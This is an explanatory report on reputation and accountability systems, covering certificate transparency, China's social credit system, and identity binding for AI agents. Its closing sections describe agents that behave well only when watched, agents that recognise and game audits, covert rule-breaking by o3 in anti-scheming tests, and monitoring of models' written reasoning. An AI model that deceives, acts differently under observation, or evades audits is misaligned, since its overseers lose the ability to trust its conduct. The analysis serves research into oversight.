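Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare uses that address for a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. An impostor with such a certificate could have watched which sites people visited or sent them to the wrong ones. All twelve certificates were in the public logs, but the first public report came on 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first certificate was issued.

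Cloudflare runs a log and a monitoring service for its customers, and it blames itself for missing the certificates. Its monitor didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare also had too many domain names and certificates to review by hand and no adequate filter, so it had left alerts off for some of its domains. Staff then misjudged two reports from outsiders that arrived on 2 and 3 September.

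Fina said the certificates were internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. When *Mis-issued Certificates for SAN iPAddress:1.1.1.1 by Fina RDC 2020* (Zhang, 2025) publicly reported that three were still valid, Fina had already revoked nine others. Microsoft's systems trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's systems didn't. Most programs that use Cloudflare's lookup service don't require certificates to be logged. Fina logged these anyway, and if it hadn't, they might have gone unnoticed.

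### Two versions of one log

A dishonest operator could keep two trees, one with a false certificate to show to victims and one without it to show to monitors. Both would pass every proof described above, because each is internally consistent. Someone would have to compare the signed roots to detect the deception.

Gossip can solve this problem without the usual risk of lies. If an operator signs two different roots for the same number of entries, the signed roots prove misconduct, and a listener can check the signatures without trusting the gossiper. Requiring timestamps from two logs also helps, because an attacker then needs both operators to cooperate. A newer design would have outside parties check each log and add their own signatures to its roots.

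Proofs of this kind do not limit the power of the firms that choose which authorities to trust. In 2015 Google was the injured party, ran one of the logs that held the evidence, and set the penalty. Mozilla discusses authorities in public, and Google did the same with Symantec. But Google wrote in 2017 that neither Microsoft nor Apple announced in advance any changes to which authorities they trusted.

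### Logs for AI agents

A similar log could protect AI agents against impersonation. Suppose a registry certifies that a key belongs to an agent run by a company, Acme, and other agents reject any credential that lacks timestamps from two logs. A hacked or corrupt registry could still certify an impostor, but Acme would find the entry by searching the logs for its own name. People could also use a log to check the intermediary that issues Friedman and Resnick's once-only names. If others accepted only logged names, anyone could compare the number of names with the number of people the intermediary says it has verified, without learning who holds which name.

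Good conduct is much harder to log than certificates are. A certificate contains one precise claim, and the site's owner knows whether they authorised its issuance. No one has the same authority to say whether an agent did careful work, and two honest customers may disagree. A log can prove when a customer posted a complaint and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the complaint is true. ERC-8004's ratings are already on a public ledger, and this hasn't made them reliable.

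Fraud by an agent also leaves less evidence. Browsers that enforce logging reject a false certificate unless the attacker has logged it, so the attacker must publish the evidence to carry out the attack. An agent that takes a payment and delivers nothing doesn't need to log anything. A marketplace could require both sides to log a signed order before payment, and a missing receipt from the buyer would then suggest that the seller didn't deliver. But a dishonest buyer could withhold the receipt for good work.

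The number of agents is another obstacle. Symantec's case took months of questions and answers about a single company, and nobody could investigate every agent in the ERC-8004 registries that way. Marketplaces might instead drop organisations that certify agents carelessly, as browsers drop careless certificate authorities. Certifiers would then have a reason to watch their agents' conduct, but they would need something other than the log to find out what the agents had done.

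## China's social credit system

Browser makers judge certificate authorities only on how they issue certificates, and their penalty ends only that business. China's social credit system covers many more kinds of conduct, and a person who breaks a rule in one area can face penalties in several others. It does not give every citizen a national score. According to MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, an all-encompassing score was not part of the original plan, and officials concentrated on building files that show whether people and companies obey the law.

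People also confuse the system with Sesame Credit, a commercial score linked to the online retailer Alibaba. According to DigiChina's *China's 'Social Credit System' Isn't What It Sometimes Seems*, Sesame is voluntary, and the idea that it is the blueprint for a government system is speculative.

### Lists, records and local scores

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the plan in its *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014). Xinhua's *China outlines its first social credit system* (2014) reports that the council wanted rewards and punishments in place by 2020 for conduct in government, commerce, social life and the courts. China Daily (2014) adds that departments would share records using people's identity card numbers and organisations' registration numbers. People can't easily change their identity numbers, so they have little chance of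 escaping a bad record by taking a new name.

The courts list people and companies that defy judgments. Under the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院关于公布失信被执行人名单信息的若干规定* (2017), a court must list debtors who can pay but refuse. It must also list those who fail to pay and hide assets, resist enforcement with violence or forged evidence, or break an order limiting their spending. It may not list a debtor merely for refusing to pay if it has already seized enough property to cover the debt. Unlike image scoring, these rules require judges to consider why somebody hasn't paid.

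Ministries and regulators keep their own blacklists, such as those of companies that owe wages to migrant workers. Under joint sanctions, one agency punishes people whom another has listed. The National Development and Reform Commission's *全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025 年版）* (2025), a national list of penalties, sets out 14 types. These include barring people on the courts' list from bidding for government contracts, setting up financial companies and becoming civil servants. A new edition, also with 14 types, replaced it in 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026).

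The website Credit China and its local counterparts also publish records of companies' penalties and honours. Some cities run pilots that award and deduct points. MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular* mentions Rongcheng, in Shandong province, as a showcase.

### A city with 389 rules

SCCEI's *Assessing China's “National Model” Social Credit System*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, summarises Liu and Rona-Tas's study of another such pilot, in a city they call Meritown to hide its identity. The city has about a million people and is one of 19, out of roughly 330, with a system of this kind.

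Under Meritown's 2019 rules, every adult starts with 1,000 points. There are 124 rules that add points and 265 that take them away. Top scorers get benefits such as cheaper heating, while the police monitor people in the lowest class. Some of the entries, including two from the pandemic, are:

| Conduct | Points |
|---|---|
| Taking part in disease control | +100 |
| 300 hours of volunteering | +50 |
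| Not wearing a mask | −10 |
| Teaching at a public school and tutoring privately | −20 |
| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 |

The system adds all conduct into one total, so 300 hours of volunteering cancel out abusing a relative. People can learn little from this total about whether someone is safe or pays debts. eBay's old score had a similar flaw because it mixed ratings from buying and selling.

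Two thirds of the punishable acts were already illegal or against regulations. The remaining third shows how much power the record keeper has. Meritown treats 71 offences as severe enough to lower a person's class at once. A quarter of these are political, and 67% of the political ones (about twelve offences) involve petitioning the local government, which is legal. Local officials can therefore count complaints about local government as bad conduct.

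The models do not guarantee that a real authority will base reputations on helping others. For example, the operator of an agent registry could give lower scores to agents that report faults in the registry, and selection based on those scores would then favour agents that do not report them.

Opportunities were also unequal, so two people who behaved equally well could end up with different scores. According to SCCEI, rural residents faced 28% of the penalties and had access to 6% of the reward opportunities, compared with 12% and 48% for urban residents.

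MERICS wrote in 2021 that pilots using points to steer behaviour beyond what the law requires had ended or become voluntary. Central guidelines from March 2025, which Backer (2025) reproduces and translates, allow local governments to evaluate individuals to help decide who gets incentives. Police monitoring of low scorers, as in Meritown, would not count as giving incentives. The guidelines also forbid using private information or information unrelated to credit.

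### Refused tickets and unpaid debts

From June 2014 the Supreme People's Court worked with transport authorities to keep defaulters off planes and trains. China Daily (2016) reports that by 31 August 2016 the system had blocked more than 4.7 million attempts to buy plane tickets and 1.55 million to buy high-speed rail tickets. A court official said the aim was to make defaulters "feel inconvenienced in every aspect of their lives".

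These figures count attempts, and one person may have tried many times. They show that the ban was enforced, but they don't measure how many people paid their debts because of it.

A court official quoted in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) said that the number of people on the blacklist fell in both 2024 and 2025, which he took as a sign that enforcement and the social credit system were having an effect. But the number would also fall if courts listed fewer people, and some names may come off without any payment because most grounds for listing carry a two-year term. A better test would compare payments by listed debtors with payments by similar debtors who were not listed.

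For *Clear Sanctions, Vague Rewards*, Engelmann, Chen and colleagues (2019) collected 194,829 entries from three lists of bad conduct on Beijing's official credit website. Of the 131,485 entries about companies with unpaid debts, 97% said the company still hadn't met its obligation. This doesn't prove that listing fails, because companies that pay may disappear from the list, and 96% of the entries had appeared on a single day in June 2018, only months before the study.

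The researchers mainly wanted to know whether people could tell which conduct leads to reward or punishment. Every blacklist entry they collected included a reason. The Redlist honours good conduct such as paying taxes or volunteering, but none of its entries explained why the honour was given. The researchers also found no scoring formula. A company could therefore learn what to avoid, but not exactly how to earn an honour.

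Engelmann and colleagues suggest several explanations. Officials may have filled the blacklists from existing legal records, which already contained reasons. They may also want to keep rewards vague, because people who know exactly what earns a reward might start to act honestly only to get it. Meritown's volunteering points illustrate that risk. Deciding whether to keep rewards vague is harder for AI agents, because cooperation in the models depends on agents knowing which acts will improve their reputation.

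Engelmann and colleagues also read official news stories about defaulters. In more than 40% of the stories, the threat of the blacklist made somebody comply immediately. But the government chose which stories to publish, so they are weak evidence of how often the threat works.

### The case for the system

A court order to pay has little value if the debtor can ignore it. Cao (2018), in *Pressure builds for court losers to obey verdicts*, calls unenforced rulings the public's top complaint after litigation. By the end of 2017, courts had published more than 9.59 million cases of people not complying with rulings. Supporters can argue that a public list lets banks, agencies and companies refuse to deal with defaulters whom the courts alone could not make pay.

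Records may also help honest parties who aren't yet known. Engelmann and colleagues note that more than 225 million people in China had no bank account. According to the State Council, lenders had issued 37.3 trillion yuan in loans by February 2025 through a platform that gives them credit information about small firms. This total doesn't show how much lenders would have lent without the platform.

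The system also appears to be popular. The political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed about 2,200 people online and found that 80% approved of social credit systems and 1% disapproved. MERICS cautions that people under an authoritarian government may not answer freely. Only 11% of respondents who lived in a place with a government pilot knew there was one, so many were also judging something they hadn't knowingly experienced.

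Approval of the system depends partly on what people have heard about it. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Kostka, 2022) describes an experiment with 750 college students, who supported the system less after learning that the state could use it for repression. According to SCCEI's summary, support dropped by 12%, and only 2.8% of 650 state media reports on the system portrayed it negatively.

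### One breach, many punishments

China's aviation regulator bans people from flying for a year if they smoke on a plane or board with a fake passport. Engelmann and colleagues found 946 people on the regulator's list in August 2018. The penalty fits the offence, because these people caused trouble on planes or at airports. A debtor on the courts' list can't fly either, although the debt has nothing to do with flying.

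Joint sanctions strengthen deterrence by adding penalties from other fields. Suppose somebody owes 100,000 yuan. If losing access to one service would cost them 30,000, they do better to keep the money. If five services refuse them at the same cost each, they lose 150,000 and do better to pay. But joint sanctions also make errors more harmful, because a person whom a court lists by mistake loses 150,000 yuan instead of 30,000.

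In one respect, joint sanctions are closer to simple standing or stern judging than to the models' shunning rule, although they are a form of shunning in the everyday sense. The shunning rule gives a donor a bad reputation even for refusing to help someone with a bad reputation, whereas an airline that turns away a listed debtor keeps its good reputation. This comparison is an interpretation, since Chinese officials don't describe joint sanctions in terms of the models' assessment rules.

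The system's penalties resemble the models' shunning rule more closely if they make it hard to recover. For example, a company that owes 600,000 yuan and earns 300,000 a year could repay its debt in two years. If 200,000 of those yearly earnings come from government contracts, and the company loses the contracts because of the debt, it needs six years. Difficulty in recovering also caused the tipping point that Wei and colleagues found in groups.

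Sanctions can also reach people connected with an offender. Under the NDRC's 2025 list, when a food company loses its licence, its legal representative and the managers directly responsible also can't apply for a new one for a time. Otherwise they could whitewash their reputation by closing the company and opening another. But a person may bear little responsibility for a company's failure. Meritown, for example, deducts points from the head of a bankrupt company, who may only have been unlucky.

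### Credit repair

New rules on credit repair took effect on 1 April 2026. They let companies and others with a bad record on the public credit platforms have it removed after correcting their conduct. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China*, from a law firm, describes three grades of record:

| Grade | Examples | Shortest time public | Longest time public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | warnings, small fines | often not published | 3 months |
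| General | large fines, confiscation | 3 months | 1 year |
| Serious | very large fines, loss of a licence, blacklisting | 1 year | 3 years |

To apply to have a record removed, a company must wait out the minimum period, correct the breach, meet all its obligations and make a public promise. If it submits false documents, the platform publishes that fact for three years, and the company can't reapply during that time.

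Under the leading eight, a bad agent regains a good reputation as soon as it helps a good recipient. Credit repair is stricter, because a company with a serious record has to wait a year even if it puts everything right on the first day. Like the waiting periods for newcomers, the delay can be useful when an agent gains more from an offence than it loses by making amends.

The city of Wugang reissued the full credit repair rules in *关于转发《信用修复管理办法》的通知* (2026). They include an exception for companies restructuring under a court-approved plan. Agencies must temporarily hide such a company's bad records and lift restrictions that could prevent the plan from working. If the plan fails, the records become visible again. The exception addresses the problem of a debtor whose record keeps it from earning enough to pay.

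A company can object to a mistake in its record, but the agency that created the record investigates the objection, normally within seven working days. If the company challenges the penalty itself through an administrative review or in court, the record usually stays public until the case ends, so a company that wins may already have lost customers.

In China's separate system of bank credit reports, a late payment could stay visible for five years even after the borrower repaid, according to He (2025), in *央行发布一次性信用修复政策 个人“免申即享*. The central bank made a one-off exception for overdue amounts of up to 10,000 yuan from 2020 to 2025 if borrowers repaid them by the end of March 2026.

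The 2025 guidelines are meant to limit officials' discretion while extending the system. Penalties that reduce someone's rights must be based on laws or regulations, and ministries must publish the conditions for being added to or removed from their blacklists. But the guidelines also call for new blacklists in property, the internet, the labour market and long-term energy contracts, and they encourage online platforms to act jointly against dishonest traders. A seller expelled from one marketplace could therefore face restrictions on others. As of January 2026, China had not enacted its planned national law on social credit, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*.

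### Rights of people and records of software

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI systems to score people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies when the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. Joint sanctions raise the concern about unrelated contexts, but the Act would not cover a court's list that officials compile and check without AI.

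The ban protects people, and several objections to social credit depend on people's rights. People need to travel, keep parts of their lives private, and complain about their government without fear. They can also change, which is a reason to let old offences fade. If software has no interests, a marketplace doesn't wrong an agent by publishing its complete record or excluding it permanently after one fraud.

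Other objections, such as those to false reports and biased record keepers, apply to software too. Punishment across fields needs a different justification for AI agents, which depends on whether misconduct in one task predicts misconduct in another. An agent that lies about prices may well lie about deliveries, but one that translates badly may still keep accurate accounts.

Agents also act for people, so if every marketplace excludes someone's only shopping agent, that person may lose access too. A public log of the agent's purchases could also reveal the person's health or politics. A score for an agent that serves a single user may in practice be a score for that user, who does have rights.

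## What a software agent's reputation can attach to and what observers can see

Chinese authorities can attach a record to an identity card number, which its holder can't easily change. AI agents have no such number, and it isn't obvious what one would refer to. An agent's reputation could belong to any of these:

- the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how it responds
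- a configured agent, meaning a model with a particular system prompt, tools and memory
- one running copy of that agent
- a cryptographic key, which lets its holder sign messages under one name
- the principal

In the donation game, the same player decides whether to help and loses partners by refusing. Its record therefore both predicts its conduct and gives it a reason to behave well. An AI agent's record might not do both, because the model and its configuration largely determine what the agent does, while the principal gains or loses the money.

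### Replaced models, copies and sold names

| Record belongs to | Operator replaces the model | Operator makes 1,000 copies | Owner sells the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | starts again | one record, shared with every other user of the model | stays with the model |
| Configured agent | starts again | one record until the copies' settings differ | stays with the old configuration |
| Running copy | starts again | 1,000 separate records | stays with the copy |
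| Key | continues | one record if the copies share a key | goes to the buyer |
| Principal | continues | one record | stays with the seller |

Suppose an agent has completed 500 good deals when its operator switches to a cheaper model that botches one job in five. If the record belongs to the key, the success rate falls only from 100% to 99.2% over the next 20 jobs, so customers have little warning. If the record belongs to the configured agent, customers see a blank record after the switch. But then an honest operator loses its good reputation with every update, and updating becomes a way to clear a bad one.

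Copies of an agent can be rated separately or together, and either method can hide cheating. If 1,000 copies each do three jobs and cheat 2% of the time, about 94% of them will have clean records, while a pooled record would show about 60 frauds. But if an attacker hijacks one copy and makes it cheat every time, the pooled record would show only three frauds in 3,000 jobs and wouldn't identify the copy customers need to avoid.

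A record tied to the principal deters best, because updating or selling the agent doesn't remove it. A record tied to the configured agent predicts conduct better, and one tied to the running copy helps contain a hijacked agent. A registry could store all three and link them. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes binding the responsible user, the agent's code and its blockchain identity together, so that nobody can quietly change the code behind a trusted name. It also proposes separate reputations for different topics, so that an agent can't use trust earned in one field to cheat in another. So far, the researchers have measured how much computation the identity checks need and simulated the reputation formula.

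Even a correctly attached record is an imperfect guide to an agent's future behavior. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that proves what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. It adds that nobody can ensure that a copy is the only one without tying it to particular hardware, and that many agents keep no memory between sessions.

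### An ID for each running copy

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance, which is roughly one chat session with one user. The first part of the ID identifies the system and changes if the developer replaces or fine-tunes the model. The second part identifies the instance. The ID can also carry or link to information such as safety test results or past incidents.

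If a user branches a conversation, the branches get separate IDs, each linked to their common ancestor. The same kind of link connects an agent to any agents it creates. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and it starts several sub-agents, perhaps through different companies. The telephone company stores each calling agent's ID. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user.

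This only works if the telephone company requires IDs. Even then, a user could break the link between sessions by copying the text of an old one into a new one by hand, and the company running the model might not notice the connection. The ID must also be hard to forge. A digital signature can show who issued it, but services must also check that the agent presenting it is the one it describes.

### Linking an agent to its principal

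Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe identity binding, which means verifying somebody's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to car registration. The public doesn't need to see the name, since an intermediary could hold it and reveal it only when needed, such as for legal action. More than one party may also be responsible for an agent, such as an employee who uses it and their employer.

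South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, show how existing login systems could do the linking. Suppose a woman wants an agent to book a flight for up to $600:

1. She logs in to an identity provider, as she might when using one account to sign in to several websites. The provider issues a token, a signed piece of data that identifies her.
2. She registers the agent with the provider. A second token describes the agent and can include its known limitations.
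3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether she has withdrawn it.
4. The agent shows the tokens to the booking site, which verifies them and enforces the limit.

The delegation token can also contain an address where the site can report what the agent did. If the agent misbehaves, the site knows whose permission the agent was using. The tokens provide an identity that a reputation can attach to, but they don't create the reputation.

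Agents can also hand work to other agents, which may do the same in turn. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the same login standard, requires services to check each handoff in the chain. No agent may pass on more authority than it has, so the booking agent couldn't let a sub-agent spend $700.

Withdrawing authority is harder than granting it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes a buyer who authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 and then lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start of the negotiation, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Without a central provider, the usual remedy is to make credentials expire quickly, which is inconvenient for long-running agents.

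### Proving personhood without giving a name

A market doesn't need to know who anyone is to stop one person from posing as many. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a credential that proves its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. Each issuer gives a person at most one. The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service, and neither the services nor the issuer can link the pseudonyms. A service can still ban somebody, because the same credential always produces the same pseudonym at that service.

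Friedman and Resnick's once-only names rest on the same idea. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, so that no single organisation controls access, but with three issuers a person could get up to three names at each service. The pseudonyms are also unlinkable across services, which keeps companies from tracking people but lets someone banned from one marketplace start with a clean record at the next.

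The credential could also show that a real person delegated to an AI agent. A marketplace could then limit the number of agents per person. But the scheme covers only people, and many agents will act for companies.

### What companies have adopted

Payment firms have gone furthest in identifying agents. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. It lets some cardholders authorise an agent to make purchases, and lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made them. Visa and Stripe launched similar services. Because banks already have to identify their customers, a card payment can be traced to a principal without a new identity system. But these services identify only the buying agent, so they don't help a customer who fears fraud find out who is behind a selling agent.

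Technical standards for credentialing agents on the open internet exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. Reid and colleagues think the closest parallel is Let's Encrypt, which solved the equivalent problem for websites by issuing free certificates automatically. They want each agent bound to a human principal in a way that lets others see when agents share a principal. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88. If 88 agents with the same principal praised a seller, a registry that bound agents to principals could count their praise as one opinion.

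Reid and colleagues found no deployed reputation system that both resists Sybil attacks and corrects for language models' tendency to pass on more praise than criticism.

### Objections to binding agents to principals

A lasting ID lets companies track an agent across services, much as cookies let them track web users, and an agent that runs for months can reveal a lot about the person it serves. An intermediary that keeps names secret reduces this risk, but hackers could steal its database and a government could demand access to it. Chan and colleagues also warn that losing anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, and they conclude that identity binding won't be appropriate everywhere.

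Strict ID requirements would exclude some honest users. People who run agents on their own computers have no company to issue IDs for them, so they could lose access to services or have to switch to a commercial provider. Chan and colleagues (2024) recommend that services continue to admit agents without IDs. A service could limit how much such agents can do.

Thieves could use stolen credentials to commit fraud in the owner's name, and the owner might be unable to prove it. The same paper therefore says that an ID probably shouldn't be the only evidence against its owner. Owners may also lend or sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people pass checks on behalf of bots, to appear if a credential has no usage limits. Expiry dates and regular re-authentication would make this harder.

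If a company can be a principal, a cheat can hide behind a shell company. Suppose it costs $500 to set up a company and a fraud brings in $5,000. The cheat can abandon the company after each fraud and still gain $4,500 each time. A registry could attach the record to the people who control the company, as China's rules do when they bar the legal representative of a food company that has lost its licence. But a cheat can pay someone else to sign the papers, so the registry would have to investigate who benefits from the company.

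Finally, the principal may not be at fault, for example if an attacker hijacked the agent or a developer changed the model. According to *AI Identity*, no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents, and the EU's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate.

### Acts that leave a trace

Knowing whose agent it was helps only if others can find out what the agent did. Several kinds of record can show part of this:

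| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | who paid, how much and when | whether the goods were any good |
| Signed receipt | that the signer accepted a statement | whether the statement is true |
| Shared log | that nobody has altered an entry | what nobody entered |
| Attested execution | which program a computer was running | whether the program did the job well |
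| Written reasoning | what the model wrote before acting | whether that was its real reason |

In attested execution, a chip signs a statement about the program it has loaded. This can reveal that an operator has replaced the model, but a model that usually gives good answers can still give a bad one.

When agents from two companies deal with each other, each company has only its own half of the record. Reid and colleagues suggest that each sign its half and add it to a shared log. Neither company can change its account later, and if the two accounts conflict, an investigator at least knows that one is wrong.

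Reid and colleagues say the best current method for detecting deception is monitoring a model's written reasoning. But training a model to be more capable can make that reasoning unreadable. They cite the system card for Anthropic's model Fable 5, which discusses this tendency.

A customer can run a program to see whether it works, but only a qualified lawyer can judge legal advice. An agent that skips a safety check may produce the same result as one that performs it, so the omission may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. A leak of confidential data may also go unnoticed, because the owner can't see what the recipient does with it.

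Collusion may leave no messages to find. Each pricing agent can learn separately that cutting prices isn't worthwhile because competitors match the cuts. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three stations after the stations adopted pricing software. The programs weren't language models and had no explicit channel for communicating. An investigator looking at one station's records would see only ordinary price changes.

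### Good behaviour only under observation

Suppose that b = 5 and c = 1, and that others see half of all decisions to help or refuse. That is above the 20% (c/b) needed for reputation to make helping worthwhile, so agents do better by helping if they can't tell which decisions others will see.

Now suppose an agent can tell when others are watching, and helps only then. Its record stays perfect, so it receives 5 and gives up only 0.5 on average. It earns 4.5 while the honest agents around it earn 4, so selection favours it. Once every agent behaves this way, each receives help only half the time and earns 2. An honest agent would then earn 1.5, so honest agents can't spread again on their own. Copying successful prompts could produce agents that help only when watched, even if nobody designs them to.

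Language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. Training reduced their frequency in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, and they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

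o3 is an old model by now, so the percentages say little about current agents. The problem of interpretation remains, because a low rate of misconduct in a test could mean that an agent is honest or that it recognised the test. Reid and colleagues describe a method for separating the two. Evaluators give an agent the same task several times and change only what it is told about monitoring, for instance that it is under evaluation or that nobody is watching. If its conduct changes, its good behaviour depends at least partly on observation. If it doesn't, the agent may still respond to cues that the evaluators didn't vary.

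### Audits, delayed outcomes and independent evaluators

Random audits can deter misconduct in decisions that others wouldn't normally see. With the same payoffs, auditors must check more than 20% of these decisions. If a caught agent missed five acts of help instead of one, the threshold would fall to 4%, but an honest agent wrongly found guilty would also miss five.

Audits are much less effective if agents can recognise them. Suppose auditors check 30% of decisions, and an agent recognises half of the audits and behaves well in those. When it sees no sign of an audit, the chance that one is under way is 17.6%. That is below the 20% needed to deter refusal, so the agent does better by refusing.

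Customers could instead judge an agent by results that appear later, such as whether its code still works after six months. The agent can't pass this test by behaving well only during an inspection, but a distant penalty deters less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, a loss of 5 outweighs an immediate saving of 1 only if it arrives within 15 turns. By the time the results appear, the operator may also have deleted the copy or replaced the model, which is another reason to attach the record to the principal.

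Independent evaluators can be unreliable. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. They cite evidence that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. An evaluation also becomes outdated as the market changes. A booking agent that did well among a handful of competitors may behave differently six months later, when dozens compete for the same places.

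To see an agent's normal conduct, evaluators would have to look like ordinary customers. This conflicts with the proposals to bind every agent to a visible principal, because a seller's agent could recognise an evaluator's name and take more care. A registry could give evaluators extra names that don't reveal who they are, but it would then have to stop them from using those names to write fake reviews.
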